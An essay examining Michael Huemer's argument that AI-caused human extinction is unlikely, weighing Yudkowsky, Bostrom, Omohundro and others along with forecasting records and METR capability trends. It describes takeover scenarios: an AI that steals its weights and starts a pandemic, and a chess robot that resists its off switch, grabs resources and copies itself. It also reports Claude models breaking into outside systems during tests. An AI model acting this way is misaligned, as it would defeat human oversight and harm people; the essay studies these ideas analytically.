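# Michael Huemer on superintelligence and the risk of human extinction

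## Huemer's verdict and the warning he answers

Michael Huemer is an American philosopher best known for defending ethical intuitionism, the view that people can know some moral truths directly, and for arguing that governments have no special right to rule. In 2023 he published *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* on his blog, Fake Nous. In it he answers Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that an artificial intelligence much smarter than people would kill everyone. Huemer thinks the danger is small but worth working on, and he worries more about malicious humans.

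In this debate, a superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks, so a program that can only play chess does not count, even if it beats everyone. Alignment means making an AI's aims match what people intend or value. Existential risk is broader than extinction risk. The philosopher Toby Ord applies the term to anything that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, including a permanent worldwide tyranny with billions of people living under it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts his definition. Huemer deals only with the narrowest case, in which AI kills every human being.

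Huemer had just written about whether "true AI" was near, and he took up the subject of extinction because some readers urged him to take the threat more seriously. In reply, he linked to *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a video interview that the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released on 20 February 2023. He also describes Ted Kaczynski, the American mail bomber who died on 10 June that year, as still in prison, so the essay was written between those two dates. He had in mind the AI systems of the time: ChatGPT, the image generator Dall-E and the software in self-driving cars.

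### The case for doom

Yudkowsky's argument has four steps:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. Its aims differ from what people want.
3. It gains enough power to act on those aims against human resistance.
4. People die as a side effect, because the AI puts the things they need, or the matter they consist of, to some other use.

In the 2023 interview, Yudkowsky allowed that the AI of the day could not end the world by itself, but he expected some of the money going into the field to achieve something eventually. In a passage that Bankless (2023) later turned into digital art, he says that "the first powerful AI is evil, nobody knows how to make it good", and that it kills everybody before anyone can find out. He doesn't expect twenty good machines to hold back the bad one, because he thinks nobody can make the good ones. To explain why people would die, Huemer picks out Yudkowsky's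 remark that "your body is made out of atoms that it could use for something else."

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky calls alignment lethally difficult, though he explains there that he is not asking for proof that a system is safe or for an exact match between its values and human ones. As Kraus explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Yudkowsky thinks humanity will have no technique good enough to keep AI systems from killing everyone on Earth.

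The best-known version of the argument behind the remark about atoms is in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom supposes that an AI able to improve its own design would get better at doing so with each improvement, until it far surpassed human ability. He calls existential catastrophe a plausible default outcome of such an explosion in intelligence, and he supports this with two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about making paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals have the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being stopped, because both help with nearly any project. Bostrom writes, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, that human beings "consist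 of useful resources (such as conveniently located atoms)" and depend on many more. A machine that cared only about paperclips would therefore have a reason to take both people's atoms and the resources they depend on.

Bostrom concludes that the outcome "could easily" be extinction, a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Huemer does not mention Bostrom or discuss either thesis by name. He objects that Yudkowsky made extinction sound almost inevitable based on theoretical reflection about intelligence, and he replies with observed cases of intelligent beings. So he addresses the conclusion of Bostrom's argument more directly than its premises.

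In 2025 Yudkowsky restated the case in a book with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using something like present techniques and understanding, everyone will die. According to Kraus, they decline to say when a superintelligence will arrive but are confident that one will, for three reasons. Company executives openly plan to build it and stand to profit, AI systems could take over AI research and speed it up, and no law of physics keeps silicon minds less capable than biological ones.

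Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have the wrong aims, and their reasons begin with how engineers make a language model. The engineers run fairly simple algorithms over trillions of words to adjust billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the output is good. Nobody can tell from the weights what the model will do in a new situation, much as parents cannot tell a child's character from its genes. Training a system to succeed also produces something that works like wanting. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps and wins, so Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to say that it wants to win, without supposing that it feels anything. Controlling what a superintelligence ends up wanting is harder. Evolution favored humans who survived and reproduced, but it produced a species that craves ice cream and Doritos. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful could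 end up with aims that match helpfulness only in the situations its makers tried. Yudkowsky and Soares compare fixing this to work on space probes, where many defects show up only after launch, on nuclear reactors, where a reaction can speed up faster than the operators can respond, and on cybersecurity, where an intelligent adversary looks for the one gap.

They have no doubt that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. They compare humanity's position to that of a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The superintelligence might think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use science nobody has yet discovered. Three chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI that steals its own weights, starts a pandemic, invents microscopic self-replicating factories and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. Sable acts for its own purposes,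 has little use for people and holds no grudge against them.

Kraus finds the book vivid but its thesis unproven. Nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what people will do before anyone builds one. The comparison with evolution, for instance, leaves out the engineers, who can pause their work, test the results and change course, whereas nobody supervised natural selection. Kraus thinks the 99.5 percent estimate is premature, but also that it is far too early for skeptics to declare victory. Huemer had already questioned in 2023 how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed, and he was more confident about the answers.

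### What Huemer concludes

Huemer comes closest to an overall verdict in his reply to the objection that if there is even a small chance that AI will kill everyone, we should try to stop it. He calls this a good point. "The odds of our building an evil, superintelligent computer are small", he writes, but the consequences are so large that people should still try to avoid it, and he is glad that safety researchers are doing so. Earlier, when considering an AI that literally has desires and understanding, he says that "it might kill us. But it probably won't."

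The first statement is about whether people will build a certain kind of machine, and the second is about what that machine would do if built. Huemer holds several intermediate claims with different degrees of confidence.

Huemer doubts that anyone will build an AI with desires in the near future and is agnostic about whether anyone will after that. He ties desires to consciousness, meaning having experiences, and sees no reason to think that current programs have any, since they only multiply and add numbers. But he admits that he does not know what causes consciousness and cannot rule out that people will one day create it. He does not say how likely a superintelligence without consciousness is, which is a real omission because that is the machine Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

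Huemer's answer to whether a conscious superintelligence would want to kill people is "Probably not." He argues that its designers would probably give it benevolent desires, and that the intelligent beings we know of do not generally set out to exterminate less intelligent ones. He concedes that the evidence is thin, since we know of only one intelligent species.

Huemer is firmest on whether a superintelligence could wipe out humanity. He thinks people will probably give themselves huge starting advantages over any such machine. If they do, he says, those advantages "simply can't be overcome even with the equivalent of perfect play," and he allows no exceptions.

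Huemer thinks an AI without consciousness could do serious harm by mistake, for example if a computer error in a weapons system triggered a war. But he thinks it "highly unlikely" that such an AI would stumble on the long and exact series of actions needed to exterminate a species that is fighting back.

Huemer does not write any of this as a formula, but his reasoning has the following shape:

P(extinction) = P(C) × P(W given C) × P(S given C and W) + P(not C) × P(E given not C)

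Here C means that someone builds a superintelligence with real desires, W that it wants to kill everyone, S that it succeeds, and E that AI without desires kills everyone anyway. If the three factors in the first product, for C, W and S, are each well below one, their product is small, which is why Huemer can be modest about each claim and still fairly relaxed about the total. The last term is easier to challenge, because he keeps it small by supposing that a machine without desires can cause extinction only by accident. If a machine can pursue a goal without feeling anything, as Stockfish seems to, his point about accidents does not cover that case.

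Taken literally, Huemer's "small" covers only the risk of an "evil" superintelligence, which is narrower than the risk Yudkowsky raised. Yudkowsky used the word "evil" himself in the interview, but the machine in his remark about atoms is only indifferent. It has a use for the atoms and no reason to leave them where they are. The odds of our building a malevolent superintelligence might be tiny while the odds of our building an indifferent one were large. Huemer could reply that designers who managed to make an AI benevolent would have ruled out indifference as well as malice. But that reply depends on their succeeding, which Yudkowsky denies.

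### Words and numbers

Huemer gives no percentage. "Probably won't" commits him only to a probability below 50 percent, and "small" is vaguer still. Other people in the debate do give figures, half-jokingly called P(doom), and these vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) lists the AI scientist Yann LeCun at below 1 percent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, at 50 percent. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century at one in ten. Many people would call a one-in-ten chance of rain "small", but Ord counts this risk among the largest humanity faces.

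In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) show how philosophers might turn an argument into a probability. Their argument has two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. We survive only if one of the premises is false, and the paper considers four ways that could happen. Science might stall, humanity might ban the research, powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying us (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that do aim to destroy us (oversight). The chance of destruction is the product of the four safeguards' chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed. The table shows how likely five imaginary people think each safeguard is to work.

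| | Science stalls | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Fan of a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

Cappelen and colleagues reject the top row because they think each safeguard faces a serious difficulty. A stall would have to happen despite the large amounts of money and talent going into AI. A ban needs the whole world to agree. Alignment is difficult because powerful systems will compete with us for resources and have reason to resent our plans to control them. Oversight has to keep working for a very long time. They conclude that the chance of destruction is at least about 5 percent. To get a lower figure, someone who gives an 80 percent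 chance to a stall or a ban must still be more than 75 percent sure that alignment or oversight will prevent destruction if neither happens.

Huemer's argument only partly fits this scheme. His benevolent designers belong under alignment, and his starting advantages serve roughly the same purpose as oversight. He does not rely on a ban, since he thinks it makes sense to continue working on AI. His doubts about consciousness are not a prediction that science will stall, because Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne define an extremely powerful system by what it can do. Someone who expected neither a stall nor a ban would need alignment and oversight each to have about a 78 percent chance of working to bring the risk down to 5 percent. That standard is demanding but hardly absurd, and Huemer's tone suggests he would think we can meet it.

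Their 5 percent covers more than the event Huemer has in mind. They count near-extinction as destruction, along with a future in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices, and they look ahead a few thousand years. The number would be lower on Huemer's stricter test. Their inputs are also only illustrations, and multiplying them magnifies every disagreement, so the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The arithmetic doesn't show which row to believe, but to use it, people have to state which safeguard they are relying on and how heavily. Huemer says only "small" and "probably", which leaves open how heavily he relies on his.

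Huemer is not known to have revised the verdict or given a figure in a later essay. He has since written "Is AI Over-Hyped?", in which he answers yes. That essay drew a reply titled *Michael Huemer Is Wrong About AI Hype*.

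## Failed predictions and the charge of hype

Huemer distrusted talk about AI's future well before he called AI over-hyped. *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* opens with a list of predictions, the oldest of which he took from Wikipedia, as evidence that AI researchers exaggerate. He then argues that people in general have "an embarrassing history of crying wolf", so the human mind must have a strong bias toward predicting disaster. He concludes that anyone who hears such a prediction, or feels inclined to make one, should discount it.

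### The predictions

The table gives Huemer's examples with his dates.

| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | A computer is world chess champion | 1968 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1968 | A mathematician and an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 |
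| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Not yet |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | A machine has the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 | Missed |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | Personal computers match the brain's computing power | 2020 | Unsettled |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | AI passes the Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | People upload their minds | End of the 2030s | Not yet due |

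Simon and Newell were among the founders of AI. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* notes that a computer chess champion took 40 years to arrive, not the ten they had predicted. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original sources for many early predictions and traces this one to a 1957 talk by Simon. Some of the optimism of those years also came from the mistaken belief that great chess playing held the key to human intellect in general, whereas Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess when it finally won.

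Muehlhauser dates Simon's claim about work to 1960, which would move the deadline up to 1980. He also thinks people exaggerate what Simon meant, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. This defense is weaker than it looks, because people would have a comparative advantage in the jobs they do least badly relative to machines, even if machines were better at every job. Simon still said that machines would be technically capable of doing all the work, which they were not in 1980.

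Huemer later added a note that the Minsky quotation may be bogus, with a link to Muehlhauser's study. The quotation comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Minsky denied having said the words and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, complained that many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and imagined Shakey roaming the moon for months, although the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that he had really predicted an intelligent system in four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that range before 1981. Huemer's case is only slightly weaker without the quotation, because Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would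 be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, is a poor example of failed prediction, because only one of his three dates had passed when Huemer wrote. He predicted that personal computers would match the brain by 2020, but nobody knows how much computing a brain does precisely enough to say whether they did. He also predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a person in conversation, by 2029. Huemer also cites HAL 9000, which Arthur C. Clarke's story placed in 2001, and Skynet from *The Terminator*, but those dates were parts of fictional plots, not forecasts.

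Famous quotations are also a biased sample of what researchers believed, because the best-known promises came from the most confident people. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists about when machines would reach adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. The first answer was wrong and the second, which ran out in 2022, was probably wrong too, but the most popular answer has held up. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares the survey with later ones and finds that Michie's researchers were not much more optimistic than modern ones. They were apparently more pessimistic than the people who made six early public statements. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect.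 The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs for narrow commercial jobs such as configuring computer orders. Researchers did promise too much, but mainly in the first two decades.

### What the record says about extinction

Nearly everyone on Huemer's list, including Simon, Newell and Kurzweil, promised that machines would soon do impressive things. Simon and Newell's failed predictions suggest that people who work on AI tend to expect it too early. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects machines to kill everyone. His argument depends on powerful AI arriving, so the record counts against anyone who claims to know that it will arrive soon, but he and Soares decline to give a date. A superintelligence could be just as dangerous if it arrived forty years later than predicted.

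Huemer's list leaves out I. J. Good, the early forecaster closest to Yudkowsky. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, predicted the kind of intelligence explosion that Bostrom later described. Muehlhauser reports that in 1962 Good guessed this would happen in 1978, and that by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. He was wrong about the timing both times, but we can't infer from either mistake what such a machine would do to people.

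A fair record would also include successes. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews admits he thought people such as Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, were unwise to stake their careers on AI being hugely important. They were right about its importance. Matthews adds that his mistake was not that he failed to adopt their exact assessment of AI's dangers, so he separates the question of AI's importance from the question of its dangers.

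Skeptics have also been right at times. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in 1965, and Muehlhauser judges his critique largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus reached his conclusions by examining the techniques researchers were using, which suggests that Huemer's arguments about how AI works should carry more weight than his list of failed predictions.

Huemer's point about crying wolf is at least about warnings, so it fits Yudkowsky better. But nobody would survive to record a correct warning of human extinction, so every past warning on record will be a false alarm, whether the danger each time was one in a million or one in three. Warnings of smaller disasters are a fairer test because people outlive those disasters, and some of these warnings have come true, such as those scientists gave about a pandemic for years before 2020. Even a good warning can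 seem to have failed if people act on it. Computers kept working on 1 January 2000 partly because programmers had spent years fixing how dates were stored.

Suppose, though, that Huemer is right and false alarms are very common. Some invented numbers show how far that should lower anyone's estimate. Say there is a 5 percent chance that a new technology threatens extinction, before anyone has commented on it. If the danger is real, people issue warnings 90 percent of the time. If it isn't, they issue them anyway 60 percent of the time. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

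P(danger given a warning) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.045 / 0.615 ≈ 7.3%

Out of a thousand such technologies, people would warn about 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 570 of the 950 harmless ones. A warning is therefore weak evidence of danger. Someone whose estimate jumped from 5 percent to 50 percent after watching Yudkowsky's interview should lower it most of the way back to 5 percent, and to that extent Huemer is right to discount the warnings.

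It can't lower the estimate below 5 percent, however. If people warned about 90 percent of technologies, whether dangerous or harmless, a warning would give us no information and the probability would stay at 5 percent. The probability would fall only if people warned more often about harmless technologies than about dangerous ones, and Huemer doesn't suggest that they do. In the original example, the absence of a warning would be reassuring, because it would lower the chance that a technology is dangerous to 1.3 percent.

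Who gives the warning also matters. In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists said it was safe. By contrast, the people worried about AI include pioneers of the field such as Hinton. Suppose leading experts raise false alarms about their own field only 20 percent of the time, and the other numbers stay the same. Their warning would then raise the probability from 5 percent to about 19 percent.

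The initial 5 percent in the calculation is an assumption. A history of false alarms can't show that the odds are "small", as Huemer thinks they are, so he has to support that view with his arguments about what an AI would want and what it could do.

### The dispute over hype

By January 2026 Huemer had returned to AI's capabilities in "Is AI Over-Hyped?", whose first skeptical section is titled "It Couldn't Very Well Be Under-Hyped." Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who counts Huemer among his favorite philosophers, replied in *Michael Huemer Is Wrong About AI Hype*. He thinks that AI is under-hyped overall and that people hype the wrong things about it, such as its water and electricity use. He thinks they should talk instead about the real chance that AI will soon bring faster economic growth than anyone has ever seen.

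Bentham's Bulldog relies on two trends. The length of the tasks AI can do consistently has been doubling about every seven months, and the number of AI models that can run has been growing 25-fold a year. He argues that after a few more doublings, AI will be able to replace any human researcher. Even if it then stopped improving, the effect would be as if the number of human researchers grew 25-fold every year. But he is skeptical of doom and of "foom", a sudden runaway growth in an AI's intelligence. He reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a reply.

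The seven-month figure comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI, and fits a curve to show how the AI's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long people take, so an AI with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance on a task that takes a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of GPT-5, a model from August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

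The trend has since sped up. In March 2025 METR projected that if it continued for another two to four years, AI would be able to do many week-long tasks. Only 20 months later, on 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the rate Bentham's Bulldog used.

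The trend in time horizons is more reliable than their exact lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

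A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Most of METR's original tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, need little background knowledge, and have answers a computer can check. The update added tasks that call for judgment, including designing new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had still risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares projections of METR's measure with data on work inside AI companies. At 80 percent reliability, the projected task lengths are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own data suggest and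 41 times as long as Google's.

So Bentham's Bulldog was right about the trend, and even too cautious, but he inferred too much from it. Task length has doubled about three more times since January, and AI still can't replace any researcher at will, though it has made research faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the change.

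The charge that AI is over-hyped looks much weaker in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Simon and Newell's prediction about a theorem has therefore come true nearly sixty years late, or somewhat less if an earlier, lesser theorem counts. One could object that Alpöge guided the work and that Bernhard Riemann had already stated the conjecture. Still, Huemer's oldest examples are now much better evidence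 that predicted advances come "later than they think" than that they "never" come.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also answers part of a complaint by Gebru and Bender (2026) in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* ("Is 'Superintelligence' Near? Don't Be Fooled by AI Companies' Hype"). They wrote after a summer of announcements about mathematics and hacking, and argued that the mathematical results were less novel than they looked, which nobody can say of this proof. They also objected that talk of "runaway models" lets companies blame their products for the companies' own failures, and that could be true however capable the models are.

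Progress of this kind makes it more likely that someone will build a superintelligence, which is only one of the premises in Yudkowsky's argument. If the events of 2026 convinced the moderate optimist in *AI Survival Stories* that science will not stall, the optimist would lose one of the four safeguards, and their estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity would double from 6.25 to 12.5 percent. The estimate would rise further only if the optimist also lost confidence in a ban, alignment or oversight, and a proof about prime numbers is not direct evidence about any of them.

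## Would an AI want to kill people?

Huemer's argument about what an AI would want begins with whether a computer program can understand or want anything at all.

### A book of 175 billion numbers

Huemer adapts the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room while people pass Chinese characters through a slot. He uses an enormous rulebook to work out which characters to pass back. The people outside think they are having a conversation, but Searle understands none of it. He concludes that a computer could also run a program perfectly without understanding anything.

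*How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* describes a version of the Chinese room in which the rulebook contains 175 billion numbers, the weights of the language model GPT-3. A sheet of numbers comes through the slot. You multiply them by numbers in the book, add up the results, and after about a million years pass out another sheet. The first sheet was someone's prompt to a chatbot, encoded as numbers, and yours is the chatbot's reply, but you don't know what either means. They might be about the colors of a sunset, and a colorblind person could do all the arithmetic without learning what those colors look like. Huemer sees no reason to think that a chatbot understands its own text, since it does nothing except this arithmetic. He says that using a trillion numbers would make no difference.

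The best-known objection to Huemer and Searle is that if anything understands the prompt, it is the whole system of person, book and paper. The person in the room does the work of a computer chip, and nobody supposes that a chip understands English. Searle denied that the whole system understands, but Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argues in *AI and Consciousness* (2025) that this denial rests on an intuition we shouldn't trust. We picture a man leafing through a thick book, but to match a modern language model, he would have to work without error for tens of thousands of lifetimes.

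Huemer's figure of a million years at least reflects the scale of the computation. At ten seconds per multiplication, with no breaks, one pass through the book takes about 55,000 years. A chatbot makes a pass for every word or piece of a word it writes, so a million years is enough for roughly one sentence. Schwitzgebel thinks that our intuitions, which we formed by dealing with people and animals, are a poor guide to such a process, but he doesn't conclude that it would involve understanding.

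Huemer also considers the objection that a computer does the same thing as a brain. He replies that people don't learn English by reading 8 million web pages, that they have seen the things the words refer to, and that a computer isn't made of 86 billion cells sending each other electrical signals. VanRullen partly agrees in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025). He assumes that experience requires grounding, meaning learned links between symbols and what a being perceives and does, and he thinks today's language models lack it. But engineers can put an AI in a robot, so the lack of grounding is a reason to doubt that current models have experiences, not that any AI could.

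Huemer's stated conclusion is more cautious than the thought experiment. Since he doesn't know what causes consciousness, he claims only that humanlike text, produced the way current programs produce it, is not good evidence of a mind. Schwitzgebel reaches nearly the same conclusion with a better argument. The viceroy butterfly has the toxic monarch's wing pattern because predators avoid that pattern, so we can't infer from it that the viceroy is toxic too. Similarly, we can't infer that language models have experiences from how they write, because engineers trained them to write like people.

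Experts disagree about whether and when AI will become conscious. In the 2026 version of *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25 percent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 percent expected it by 2100. He thinks that nobody knows, and that nobody will know before companies have built thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is in dispute. Huemer's agnosticism about the long run is therefore reasonable. But if the danger depended on consciousness, that agnosticism would leave us unable to say how great the danger is.

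### The narrow path

Huemer thinks the danger largely depends on consciousness, because he expects an AI without desires to kill only by mistake. His example is Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber car hit and killed in March 2018 as she walked a bicycle across a road. By Huemer's account, the software detected her six seconds before the collision but didn't recognize her as a person until it was too late, possibly because of the bicycle. The human backup operator wasn't watching the road. No person who was watching would have made that mistake, so Huemer grants that machines without understanding might in some ways be more dangerous than conscious beings. But the car only failed to brake, and didn't swerve toward Herzberg as she moved or drive off the road to hit her.

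To kill everyone, an AI would have to pursue people as they hid, fought back and tried to shut the machines down, and it would have to counter everything they tried. Huemer describes this as "an extremely specific, narrow path" through a huge space of possible actions, and he finds it very hard to see how a programming error or a strange input would send a computer down it. He also argues that only a tiny number of the sets of weights that training might produce would lead a system to wipe out humanity.

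Huemer is right that random errors are unlikely to cause human extinction. If extinction takes twenty steps and a malfunctioning system has a one in ten chance of taking each one by accident, its chance of completing all twenty is one in a hundred billion billion.

That calculation treats each step as a separate accident, but a system that pursues a goal doesn't pick its steps at random. Beating a chess grandmaster also takes a series of moves that a program choosing legal moves at random would practically never find, and nearly every possible set of weights for a neural network would play just as badly. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero wins reliably. Its training adjusted the weights toward play that won, and during a game it looks ahead and chooses moves by where they lead. If the opponent finds a good defense, it searches for a way around it. Huemer himself says that AlphaZero would beat the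 champion Magnus Carlsen with near 100 percent certainty, so he already accepts that a program without feelings can find an unlikely series of steps that defeats an intelligent opponent.

A reader who commented on the essay also uses AlphaZero as an example, and suggests that Huemer may be confusing consciousness with agency, which is a matter of taking steps to achieve objectives. The reader says AlphaZero already has "desires" of a kind, because it aims to maximize its chances of winning. The agent that Yudkowsky fears need not feel anything either.

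Huemer could insist that AlphaZero doesn't literally want to win. Schwitzgebel would say that whether we describe a machine as "wanting" something is partly a matter of practical convenience, though whether it has experiences is not. The description we choose won't change what the machine does. VanRullen quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines analyzing a program and finding that it will destroy the human race if anyone runs it. Russell says that learning the program will also be conscious makes no difference to the prediction. Similarly, Anthropic did not need to settle whether its Claude models feel anything before it concluded, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that they had recklessly broken into real outside systems while pursuing the test exercises they were given.

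The reader is less alarmed than Yudkowsky, though, and doubts that such an agent is inevitable, because the methods behind language models like GPT-4 weren't producing anything close to one. This was a fair description of early 2023. But Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that engineers can place a language model inside a larger program that prompts it for a plan, carries out the plan and revises it based on the results. He expects people to build more and more of these agents, because a system that can carry out complex plans by itself can replace human labor. METR's tests of long tasks already use such agents.

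Part of Huemer's argument still holds. Training can make an AI very good at finding the few courses of action that would achieve a goal, but only if it has learned to pursue that goal. Unless someone trains an AI to exterminate people, it will cause extinction only if killing everyone helps it achieve some other goal or is a side effect of its actions.

### The chess robot's off switch

The reader's reason to expect this comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued for instrumental convergence before Bostrom made the idea famous. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. The definition applies whatever the goal is and however the system was built. His example is a robot that wants only to play good chess. If someone turns it off, it will play no more chess, so it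 will try to stop them. It will also try to get more space, energy and matter, because they would help it play better, and it has no particular reason to care who gets hurt. It will also break into other machines and copy itself. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro says that his nine-year-old nephew easily follows the argument about the off switch, although very smart people still dispute it.

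The logic is simple partly because the robot has only one goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent may find power useful and still not pursue it, or may pursue some power without trying to take permanent control of humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI with several goals might hold back for similar reasons. Omohundro's argument leads to extinction only if the AI cares so little about people that it would accept their destruction to gain more power.

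Tarsney thinks there is still some truth in the idea, which he explains using decision theory. He imagines an agent with random preferences, so every outcome is equally likely to be its favorite. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. If the agent lets people switch it off, it gets one particular outcome, and if it resists, it can choose among the other nine. Its favorite will be among those nine 90% of the time, so 90% of such agents would resist, even though they want different things.

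Often, though, neither option gives an agent more power. If one choice leaves outcomes A and B open and the other leaves C and D, we can't predict which the agent will take without knowing what it wants. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may be of limited use for predicting what AI will do, though he thinks it is more informative about an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Random preferences also represent our ignorance of what the agent wants, but engineers don't assign goals at random, and Huemer expects them to choose good ones.

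### Ants and clever people

Huemer prefers to look at intelligent beings we can observe. People are vastly smarter than ants and haven't tried to exterminate them. People with high IQs don't generally try to kill off people with low ones. He adds, without citing a study, that high-IQ people are much less likely to want to harm others. He infers that conscious superintelligent machines would probably be even less prone to crime than smart humans.

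Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from ants, that an AI could kill people without trying to. Ants die when people put up a skyscraper where there used to be an ant heap, but "we're not trying to kill the ants; we're trying to build a skyscraper," he told the journalist Ezra Klein. The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes this remark in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, an essay that criticizes Yudkowsky for never explaining how anyone would build a superintelligence.

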